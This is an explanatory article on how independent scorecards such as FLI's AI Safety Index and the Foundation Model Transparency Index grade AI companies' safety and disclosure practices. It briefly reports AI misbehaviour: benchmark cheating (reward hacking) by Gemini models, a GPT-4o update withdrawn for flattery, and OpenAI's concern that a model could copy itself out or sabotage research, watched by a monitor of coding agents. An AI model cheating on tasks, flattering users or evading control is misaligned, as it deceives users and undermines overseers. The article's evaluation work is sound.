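# How independent scorecards grade AI companies on safety

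## What a company safety scorecard is

A company safety scorecard is a published comparison that gives each of several AI companies a grade or score for its safety practices. Non-profits and university groups outside the companies produce most scorecards, and a single researcher produces one. They base the grades on what each company has published about its testing and internal rules, along with what journalists and independent researchers have found. The grades reflect how the company behaves, such as whether it looks for dangerous abilities in a model before releasing it, or whether an employee who thinks a release is reckless has anyone to tell.

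The fullest example is the AI Safety Index (the Index) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) introduced it as the institute's first safety scorecard of leading AI companies. FLI published the first edition as *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), followed by three more titled *AI Safety Index*, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

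In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+, and Mistral ranked last with an F. News stories repeat these grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Anthropic at C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as failing. The C+ is a grade for Anthropic as a company, though a reader who sees it in a headline could easily mistake it for a grade for Claude, Anthropic's model.

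### Company grades and model scores

Testing a model is different from grading a company, and two public trackers that test models launched at the start of December 2026. One has a confusingly similar name, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. Artificial Analysis benchmarks AI models, and its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the firm sends each model harmful requests along with harmless ones on similar subjects. It measures how many harmful requests the model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers, then averages the two rates, giving more weight to refusals. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would come top. Four of the five test sets are public. Artificial Analysis built the fifth to test whether models still refuse when a request uses common tricks to get round refusals. For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves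 out topics such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

The other is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, one per model. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, keep the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and test new models as they come out. One benchmark covers reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task; the score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, in reports dated six days apart. Google DeepMind's score as a company would depend on whether one averaged these results, used the flagship's, or used the worst. Press coverage also compared models rather than companies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*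 (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models, whose files anyone can download, fared worst.

However many models Gray Swan tests, its results leave out much about the company. A refusal rate, for example, doesn't show whether a company has kept its safety pledges or who can stop a release. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain red lines. FLI also found it unclear who inside Google DeepMind can halt a release against its executives' wishes.

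The two approaches overlap. Four of the 37 items on which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compared companies in July 2026 are sets of benchmark results for each company's flagship model. In July 2025, FLI also used results from a contest, run on Gray Swan's platform with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. FLI dropped those results from the next edition because nobody could repeat the contest on newer models. But benchmark results are a small part of the Index, and they can contrast with a company's other results. Alibaba Cloud's models did better than FLI expected on the July 2026 benchmarks, and the company got a C- for Current Harms, the part of the Index that includes them. It got an F for Risk Assessment, which covers how the company examines its own models.

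### What the graders read

Most of the evidence behind the Index comes from the companies themselves, including policies, blog posts, research papers, and transcripts of their leaders' interviews and statements to legislators.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is a document published with a model that describes the company's tests and safeguards for it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades the two separately because a company can write an excellent policy and then test very little, or the reverse. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies pledged to write frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk and conditions for pausing development. All six companies in the first edition of FLI's scorecard had signed the pledge, and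 FLI found that three of them had published a framework by December 2024. In July 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had not published one.

System cards often describe work by an *external evaluator*, an outside organisation that tests a model, often before release. Graders give this work particular attention because the company is otherwise evaluating its own models, though an evaluator that the company chooses and pays is only partly independent.

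The remaining evidence comes from third parties or from asking the companies. Third parties supply benchmark results and news reports. News reports matter more than their number suggests, because they are often the only source on things a company would rather keep quiet. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Index with a public whistleblowing policy, and according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it published the policy only after journalists had revealed the restrictive clauses in it. FLI also surveys companies for information they have not published. Their answers are *voluntary disclosure*, meaning that no law requires a company to give them.

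### From indicators to a published grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) starts by choosing *indicators*, the practices or facts on which it compares companies, such as whether a whistleblowing policy is public. It groups the indicators into *domains*, and each company receives one grade per domain. In July 2026, FLI used six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance & Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential Safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.

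An indicator is only useful if there is enough public evidence to tell companies apart on it, so a scorecard may leave out important practices. For example, FLI considers it critical that companies protect their model weights, the files that hold a trained model, but leaves this out because companies rarely disclose how much they spend on it. FLI looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their systems pose.

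Then FLI picks the companies. For the July 2026 edition, it used the 11 April rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered which companies were still investing in new frontier systems, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

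Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) next search public material, using the same methods and standards of evidence for each company, and sort what they find by indicator into *grading sheets*. They prefer a company's own documents to second-hand accounts. In July 2025, FLI conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" because it rewarded companies for regulating themselves and publishing the results, which Chinese companies, already under state regulation of generative AI, had less reason to do. Since December 2025, the sheets have therefore included a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. The July 2026 sheets added provisions from American state laws, such as California's SB 53. Reviewers may use this legal material as context, but FLI doesn't tell them to grade by it.

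FLI runs the survey at the same time as the search. For the July 2026 edition, it emailed 35 questions to the companies on 20 April and copied the answers it received into the grading sheets, marked as coming from the company. Both the survey and the search stopped on 3 June, the *evidence cut-off*, which is the date after which new information no longer counts towards a grade.

That same day the sheets went to the *reviewers*, a panel of seven outside experts who assign the grades. Most are professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades in the domains he or she knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. FLI then averaged the grades.

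In the last step, FLI publishes a report that includes the full grading sheets and survey answers, so anyone can look up the evidence reviewers had on, for example, Meta's bug bounties. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can see the evidence but largely have to trust how reviewers turned it into a letter grade.

The grades also go out of date quickly. The December 2025 edition came with a note that its evidence stopped on 8 November and did not cover four major models released since then by Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the two model trackers launched in December 2026, the evidence behind the latest company grades was six months old.

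### Four editions of the Index

The figures below come from each edition's own report. Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same company, which changed its name in 2025.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | xAI, Zhipu AI (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to public sources; OpenAI declined) |
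| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

The Future of Life Institute has published two different counts for one number in the table, the number of indicators in the July 2025 edition. The July report gives 33, which matches the list printed in it, but in December 2025 the institute wrote that the edition had 34. The later figure looks like a mistake.

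The list of indicators changed most between the first edition and the second, when FLI cut it from 42 to 33. FLI dropped carbon offsets and the collection of training data from the web, for example. Since then it has kept the list fairly stable so that readers can follow a company from one edition to the next. The panel has changed more, although four people (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have sat on it every time. FLI began grading DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026.

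A fifth edition does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. It may come soon, since FLI describes the Index as biannual and published both earlier winter editions in December.

### Other scorecards, and what FLI wants from its own

Other groups grade companies on narrower evidence. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates companies on their published safety frameworks. For his project AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman looks at what companies do to avert catastrophic risks and tracks the technical safety research they publish. He last updated it in September 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford research centre began in October 2023, scores developers on what they disclose about their models. Researchers have also used information that companies made public to score them against the voluntary commitments they made to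 the White House in 2023.

These efforts draw on one another. SaferAI supplied both the indicators and the evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's Index, and the Existential Safety domain builds on AI Lab Watch's list of research. The Index's reviewers still set the grades themselves. But if SaferAI and the Index both rate a company's framework as weak, that agreement amounts to less than two independent findings, because both groups read the same document with much the same checklist.

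FLI openly wants the Index to change how companies behave. In a two-page summary of the July 2026 edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2026), it argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that making practices visible and comparable can counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also hopes to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments.

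FLI also campaigns on AI policy, and this is where the Index is most open to criticism. Two months before announcing the third edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), FLI issued a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. It then made endorsement of that statement an indicator in the Index. Two other indicators in the same domain, Information Sharing, cover whether the company filled in FLI's survey and its stance on AI safety regulation, on which FLI has its own views.

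This probably doesn't affect the grades much, though the effect is hard to measure because each reviewer decides how much weight to give an indicator. The overall score is an average of six domains, so losing even a full letter grade in Information Sharing lowers it by only about 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. Still, a company that thinks a ban on superintelligence is a bad idea can fairly complain that it loses credit on that one indicator for disagreeing with the publisher.

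## Asking companies for information they have not published

Companies do not publish some of what a grader would like to know, such as how long outside testers had with a model or who looks into an employee's complaint. FLI tries to fill these gaps with its company survey. The 2026 survey is mostly multiple choice, and companies had just over six weeks to fill it in and could skip any question. According to its headings, it has 16 questions on whistleblowing, 6 on external testing before release, 3 on the use of new models inside the company, and 9 on safety practices and teams.

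That makes 34 questions, the number in the instructions to companies, but elsewhere in the same report the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives 35. The higher number looks right, since there are seven questions under the testing heading. FLI reworked that section for 2026 to ask about evaluators' ties to the company, and it probably forgot to update the heading. It also seems to have left in an old list of models. The list omits Mistral and names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

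Many of the questions offer a range of answers from weak to strong. For example, on how quickly a company must deal with a whistleblower's report, the weakest answer is no deadline. The strongest is an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, plus the right to go to a regulator if the company misses these dates. Ranking the answers makes companies easy to compare. It also shows what FLI thinks good practice looks like, both to companies that want to improve and to those that only want to look good.

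### The rule against secrets

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells companies not to include anything confidential in their survey answers, because it publishes every answer in full after grading. The reviewers therefore see no survey answers that stay private. In July 2025 FLI posted each company's answers as a separate PDF, linked from *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), and in 2026 it printed them at the back of the report.

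The main benefit of publishing companies' answers is that anyone can contest them. For example, FLI asked whether companies had commissioned tests from organisations with no financial or governance ties to them. Meta said yes and listed Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, first. But Meta had bought a large stake in Scale AI the year before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the deal as a major acquisition. No answer from Meta appears under the follow-up question about evaluators' ties. If the answers had been private, a reviewer might have missed this, and nobody else could have noticed it.

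Outsiders can also catch inconsistencies and errors. Google DeepMind ticked a box saying that it had documented every change made to its model after the final safety tests, but wrote in the comment field that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro left out some minor changes. An identical comment appears under OpenAI's name in the printed survey. This is almost certainly FLI's mistake, so readers can't tell what OpenAI answered.

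The rule keeps out anything a company can't safely say in public. A company that has had outsiders attack its defences against theft of its model weights would be foolish to send FLI the results. In the comment box at the end of the survey, OpenAI described its security work by listing a bug bounty, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and a grant programme, none of which is secret. OpenAI also said that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, so a company couldn't use the survey to share those findings with reviewers even if it wanted to.

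The rule probably also makes the answers more guarded. When FLI asked which forms of retaliation OpenAI's whistleblowing policy explicitly prohibits, OpenAI ticked none of the boxes and wrote a short legal argument that includes the phrase "Notwithstanding the way this question is worded". Anthropic answered several questions mainly by linking to documents already online. The survey therefore yields less new information than its length suggests.

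### What the 2026 answers added

Meta told FLI that it has a whistleblowing policy but doesn't publish it. FLI asked why on its form, and Meta replied that all its staff can read the policy and that its public code of conduct summarises it, which doesn't really explain why the policy is unpublished. Anthropic said that it had posted an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, and that it keeps a broader whistleblowing policy internally. Google DeepMind and Z.ai ticked "No changes since last year", which skips the whole block of questions, so readers have to look up the two companies' answers in an earlier edition.

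OpenAI's policy is public, but the boxes it ticked make the gaps easier to see. On a list of five kinds of concern that a policy might cover, OpenAI did not tick misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. It also did not tick former employees on the list of people the policy protects from retaliation. Anthropic and Meta ticked everything on both lists.

OpenAI also gave the most useful answer in the survey, to the new question about companies' ties to their external testers. It listed three testers as having no financial or governance ties to it and no commercial dependence on it: the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. For three others (Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio), it said only that they had no governance ties, which suggests that it pays them. It didn't put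 Gray Swan or FAR.AI, which had also tested GPT-5.5, in either group. OpenAI gives all its testers free credits to use its models, which it doesn't count as a financial tie.

Google DeepMind said that it pays its evaluators, checks their independence beforehand and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. It also said that it publishes its own summary of their findings and has the final say over what the summary includes. OpenAI likewise decides which outside findings appear in its system cards, and testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. METR published such results after OpenAI reviewed them, and said that the review had not changed its conclusions.

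The companies differed in how much external testing they reported. Meta named eight outside firms, Anthropic named only the UK's AI Security Institute and linked to its system cards for the rest, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing. Only two companies said how long their testers had continuous access to a model, and both chose the option equivalent to two to three weeks.

OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished checking the model for dangers only after "broad internal deployment", which FLI defines as many teams having access for normal use. Some risks exist even without a public release. OpenAI wrote in the same block that a model with strong hacking skills could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It said another model monitors its internal coding agents, reading their full conversations and raising an alert when an agent seems to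 act against the user's intent. In July 2026, FLI recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins.

### Safety teams and emergencies

The last block of questions asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and say roughly how many researchers and engineers they have. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic linked to its teams' web pages, and Meta named two teams. A headcount is about the simplest measure of how much a company spends on safety, and disclosing it reveals few trade secrets, so it is disappointing that three much larger companies left it out.

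FLI also asked whether companies must tell an outside authority when testing shows that a model exceeds their own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they never release it. OpenAI answered that it has no written policy requiring this. Google DeepMind quoted its safety framework, under which it "aims" to share relevant information with governments where appropriate.

Companies then rated how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", and OpenAI "implementation in progress". Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were asked to name the missing parts and say when they would be ready, but neither Anthropic nor Meta did so.

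Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures on the list, including a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to return to an older model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs instead of ticking boxes, and described using its rollback system in 2025 to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. A reviewer has to decide whether ticking all five measures should count for more than documenting one real rollback.

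Another question was about a demanding test in which a company trains a copy of its model to be good at something dangerous, such as designing a biological agent, to see how far a determined attacker could get. OpenAI did not run this test for GPT-5.5. It argued that outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights they don't have, and that testing a version trained to comply with every request was enough. That reasoning is sound as long as nobody steals the weights. OpenAI had run the harder test on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

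### Letting companies argue with their scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index handles the same problem with a much longer questionnaire and a round of negotiation. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, many of them on topics that have little to do with safety, such as where training data came from or how much energy training used. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet themselves. For the second, they asked developers to supply the information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for the change: a developer is less likely to miss something about its own model, a direct answer is easier to score than a vague passage in a blog post, and searching takes researchers a lot of time.

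The Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted 19 developers, and 14 agreed to take part. In February 2024, each sent a report addressing all 100 indicators for its flagship model. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. In April, the researchers returned the scored reports, and developers contested individual points by email and in video meetings, often supplying more information. Each developer then approved its report for publication. Like FLI, the researchers gave credit only for information that became public.

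Developers disclosed 233 pieces of new information through this process, an average of 16.6 each. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model for 74 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, produced the first model card for Jurassic-2. OpenAI's only addition was to clarify that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough. The largest category of new information was about human labour used to create training data, and much of that was companies explaining that they didn't use any.

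The average score rose from 37 to 58, but most of this apparent progress in openness came from asking companies for information they had not published. Bommasani and colleagues attribute 14.2 points of the 2024 average to these new disclosures, without which it would have been about 44.

| Edition | How the researchers got the information | Developers scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
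| October 2023 | Own search of public sources | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Reports from all 14 developers | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Reports from 7 developers, own search for 6 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2025 fewer companies were willing to report. The researchers contacted 23 and got only 7 reports, all from companies that had taken part the year before. They wrote reports themselves for six others that they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched for information alongside the researchers. For the average company, it found information they had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so people still had to check everything.

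The researchers also changed the questions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. Several became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The researchers became more lenient in one respect. A developer that lacked a piece of information, such as the energy use of rented computers, could earn the point by saying so and naming the company that had it.

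The average fell to 41. Wan and colleagues read this as a decline in transparency, and some of it clearly is. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. But the 17-point drop is weak evidence of how far any company's behaviour changed, because the 2025 scores used mostly different questions and covered a different set of companies. Mistral, which sent in a report in 2024 but not in 2025, fell by 37 points, more than any other company. The three top scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all wrote their own reports, while the researchers wrote the reports for the bottom three (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI). Anthropic also sent no report, though, and it still got credit for nearly everything that OpenAI got credit for, as well as for some things that OpenAI did not.

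All 13 companies could contest their draft scores in 2025, including those that hadn't sent a report. On average, they corrected or added something on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. FLI's method has no such round. Its reviewers get the evidence on the day the survey closes, so a company learns of any apparent misreading of its documents at the same time as everyone else. The drawback of letting companies contest scores is that it mostly corrects scores that are too low, since companies have no reason to point out credit they didn't deserve.

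### Accepting documents in confidence

Outside AI, some raters accept internal documents. S&P Global, a financial data company, scores thousands of firms on environmental, social and governance practices in its Corporate Sustainability Assessment. Each firm fills in a long questionnaire and uploads documents to support its answers. S&P accepts only public evidence for some questions, but it accepts internal documents for many others. Its analysts check the answers against the documents. S&P then publishes the scores and keeps the internal documents confidential.

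With AI companies, this would let reviewers look at security audits, full reports from outside testers and the results of emergency drills. There is some evidence that companies have more to show. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they are much more open with their customers than they can be in public. The researchers also note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to give certain information to regulators and to businesses that build on their models, but not to publish it. They suggest that giving credit for such limited disclosure could encourage more of it.

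If companies gave FLI their evidence in private, readers would have to take the grade on trust. Nobody outside could have spotted Scale AI on Meta's list if Meta had submitted the list confidentially. FLI would also have to protect secrets that competitors and governments would like to steal. Its reviewers, mostly academics in the same field as the companies, would have to sign confidentiality agreements that might restrict what they could say elsewhere. S&P's mix of public and private evidence, which varies by question, seems a better model than full secrecy. FLI could keep its present rule for whistleblowing policies, which companies can publish with little risk, and accept private evidence only on security.

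### Why companies answer or decline

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives companies a small incentive to reply, because taking part counts towards their Information Sharing grade. Companies that reply also get some good publicity. When five did so in December 2025, FLI called it "a win for transparency" at the top of its press release. FLI names the companies that don't reply, but it doesn't report their reasons.

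The Foundation Model Transparency Index asked developers for information they had not published. Some developers said in 2024 that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Among those that declined in 2025, one said it doesn't see itself as an AI developer, one said its team was too busy, and one said this sort of transparency isn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The last excuse is hard to accept because the three highest scorers that year all sell mainly to businesses.

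Companies that take part have better reasons for leaving particular questions blank. They told Bommasani and colleagues that details of training data could expose them to lawsuits and that details of a model's design are trade secrets. Sometimes the company didn't have the information, or only a supplier or customer had it. In large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before releasing anything. In 2026, Z.ai told FLI that it has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control but hasn't published it because the field is changing quickly and much remains uncertain.

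Some companies respond to one scorecard but not another. Z.ai has answered every edition of FLI's survey but didn't reply when the Stanford-led team wrote to it in 2025 under its old name, Zhipu AI. Meta sent that team a report in both 2024 and 2025 but didn't answer FLI's survey until 2026. Anthropic stopped sending the team reports in 2025, the same year it began answering FLI's survey. Workload may explain some of these differences, since FLI's 35 skippable questions take much less effort than the Stanford-led team's 100 indicators, but it can't explain Meta's responses, because Meta did the longer task first.

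Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies disclose just enough to stay out of the bottom group, because they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

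## Selective, false and missing answers

In its July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. The assumption covers system cards, safety frameworks and survey answers. Companies also choose what to disclose, so when a company discloses little, FLI finds it hard to tell whether its practices are poor or whether it has good ones it hasn't made public.

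A survey answer can mislead a reviewer in five ways. It can be false, true but selective, ambiguous, about a different model, or true of a written policy but not of what the company does. FLI does not accuse any company of lying in the survey.

### True answers that mislead

Some of FLI's questions let companies answer selectively. FLI asked for the highest level of access any outside tester had to the model, and the longest time any tester had it. A company could give one tester an unrestricted model for a month, give five others the public version for two days, and truthfully pick a strong answer to both questions. On access, OpenAI answered that it had provided a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, but readers can't tell how many of its testers got that version.

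Counting the testers a company lists can also mislead. OpenAI included METR among the organisations that have no financial ties to it, but said in its answer to the previous question that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 and chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked capacity. Of the organisations OpenAI described as free of financial ties, only the American and British governments' testing bodies tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI disclosed all of this, so a reviewer who read both answers would get the count right.

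Unclear questions often lead to ambiguous answers. FLI asks companies about tests commissioned from organisations with no financial ties to them. Commissioning a test usually means paying for it, so a company that read the question strictly could hardly ever answer yes. Google DeepMind answered yes, then explained that it pays its evaluators. That is a reasonable reading of a badly worded question, but a reviewer who saw only the "yes" would credit the company with more independence than it claimed.

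The companies' ratings of their own safety frameworks have the same weakness. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", but its comment limits this to the safeguards required by the framework and "the risks we have detected". If a framework requires stronger security only once a model reaches a dangerous ability, a company could choose "fully implemented" without building that security. OpenAI's self-rating was weaker than Meta's, which could mean that OpenAI has done less or read the options more strictly.

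When asked about its plan for keeping advanced AI controllable, Anthropic ticked the option for a plan that exists only internally. In the box for explaining why the plan was unpublished, it linked to a document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Readers can't tell whether that document is the plan or a substitute for it.

### Answers about another model or an earlier year

FLI told companies to answer the questions on external testing about their most capable publicly deployed model, but it printed an outdated list of models below that instruction. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic followed the instruction rather than the list. Anthropic, for example, linked to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, although its entry on the list was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meta listed its testers without naming a model. It probably meant its newer model, Muse Spark, because it linked to a safety report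 on that model elsewhere in the survey. But a reader who relied on FLI's list would credit the tests to Meta's entry there, Llama 4 Maverick.

Even an up-to-date list wouldn't solve the problem completely, because companies often use evidence about one model to support claims about another. Google DeepMind told FLI that it considers Gemini 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. It published a full framework report for that model, and cited that report to explain why the model card for 3.1 Pro had less detail. OpenAI's answers refer to GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-4o and gpt-oss as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI labelled each one, but a reviewer skimming the answers could easily think all the work described was on GPT-5.5.

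The instruction also excludes models a company has not released to the public, which can be its most dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic described how its Mythos model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. Mythos was not on general release, so an answer about Claude Opus 4.7 fully met FLI's instruction, even though it gave reviewers no information about who had tested Mythos.

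Google DeepMind and Z.ai chose the "No changes since last year" option on whistleblowing. This option saves companies time, but the new answer can only be as accurate as the old one. It is also unclear which old answer Z.ai meant, since it filled in both of FLI's 2025 surveys.

### Policies that companies don't follow

Most of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) whistleblowing questions are about what a company's policy covers, so a company can truthfully tick every box and still punish people who speak up. Meta ticked every kind of concern and every group of protected people, and FLI called Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable. But reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. They could do this because FLI has separate indicators for a company's whistleblowing policy and its record.

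Beyond whistleblowing, FLI found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial behavior or lobbying on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a problem for a scorecard that has to rely on what official documents say, especially in the Safety Frameworks domain, where reviewers grade the documents themselves.

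An answer can also be false without anyone lying. An employee might fill in the form without knowing that another team changed the model after the final tests. FLI put a Google DeepMind comment under OpenAI's name, apparently through a copying error, and this had the same effect on readers as a false answer from OpenAI.

### Why silence should give a company away

Economists developed a theory of voluntary disclosure by studying sellers who know more than their customers. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) included a model in which buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a paper on warranties and private disclosure the same year, and economists usually credit both. They concluded that if buyers can check claims and assume the worst when a seller withholds information, every seller except the worst will disclose.

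To see why, suppose that AI companies' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free. If all of them stay silent, readers can only assume that each is average, at 50. Every company above 50 then does better by disclosing its quality. Once they do, the silent companies lie between 0 and 50, so readers put them at 25. Now every company above 25 gains by disclosing, which lowers the silent average to 12.5, and so on, until only a company at 0 has nothing to gain.

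In practice disclosure costs something, such as lawyers' time or the risk of a lawsuit. Call the cost *c* points, and suppose that companies below some quality *t* stay silent. Readers put the silent companies at their average, *t*/2. A company exactly at the threshold gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't, and these must be equal, since otherwise the company would clearly prefer one or the other. So:

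*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosing takes 10 points from a company, companies above 20 disclose. A company at 30 gets 20 points if it discloses and 10 if it stays silent. A company at 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 10. If disclosing takes 25 points, half of the companies stay silent, and at 50 or more, none disclose.

A missing answer is therefore more suspicious when the company could easily have given it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left out the headcounts of their safety teams, which they could have estimated in an afternoon. A missing answer about how a company protects its model weights is much weaker evidence of a problem, since even a company with excellent security has good reason not to publish the details.

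The July 2026 results look roughly as the theory predicts. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four. Meta answered for the first time and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

But this is weak support for the theory, because answering the survey can itself raise a company's grade by earning credit under Information Sharing and giving reviewers more evidence in other domains. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87, a gap that answering the survey could easily explain on its own. xAI also had more serious problems than not answering the survey. Reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children on a large scale.

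### When nobody can check the answer

The theory fails if readers can't check claims. A company at 10 can tick the same box as a company at 90, so readers have no reason to believe either. Readers also learn much less from silence, because a company with nothing good to report could have ticked the box anyway. Readers can't check much of FLI's survey. They can read the whistleblowing policy that OpenAI linked to, but they have only Z.ai's word that it ran a live emergency drill in the past year.

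Honesty then depends on what a company stands to lose. If it cares only about its own interests, it will tell the truth when

*chance of detection* × *penalty* > *gain from lying*.

Suppose a company would gain 10 points from a lie and lose 100 if it were caught. The company stays honest as long as the chance of detection is above 10%. If the chance is only 2%, the penalty has to be more than 500 points to have the same effect.

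A large AI company gains little from one false answer. In a domain with four equally weighted indicators, raising one by a full letter grade lifts the overall score by about 0.04 points. The penalty could be large, since a news story about a company lying about safety would do far more harm than a slightly lower grade. FLI also publishes the answers, and some employees will know if one is false. Detection is less likely when only a handful of people know the truth, as with the terms of a contract with an outside tester.

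Outright lies in the survey are therefore probably rare. Selective and ambiguous answers are a bigger worry because they can bring much of the same gain with almost no penalty. If a journalist exposes such an answer, the company can point out that everything it wrote was true.

### Readers are too trusting of silence

The theory also holds only if readers treat silence as bad news, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver, who must act either way.

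In a made-up example of such a game, the sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it to the receiver or leave a blank, but can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. If senders hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest, the average hidden number is 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 for a blank is then guessing too high, and a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. If receivers guessed 1 for every blank, senders would gain by showing every number above 1.

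In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so they disclosed much less than the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders withheld information because they correctly expected to benefit from it. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information.

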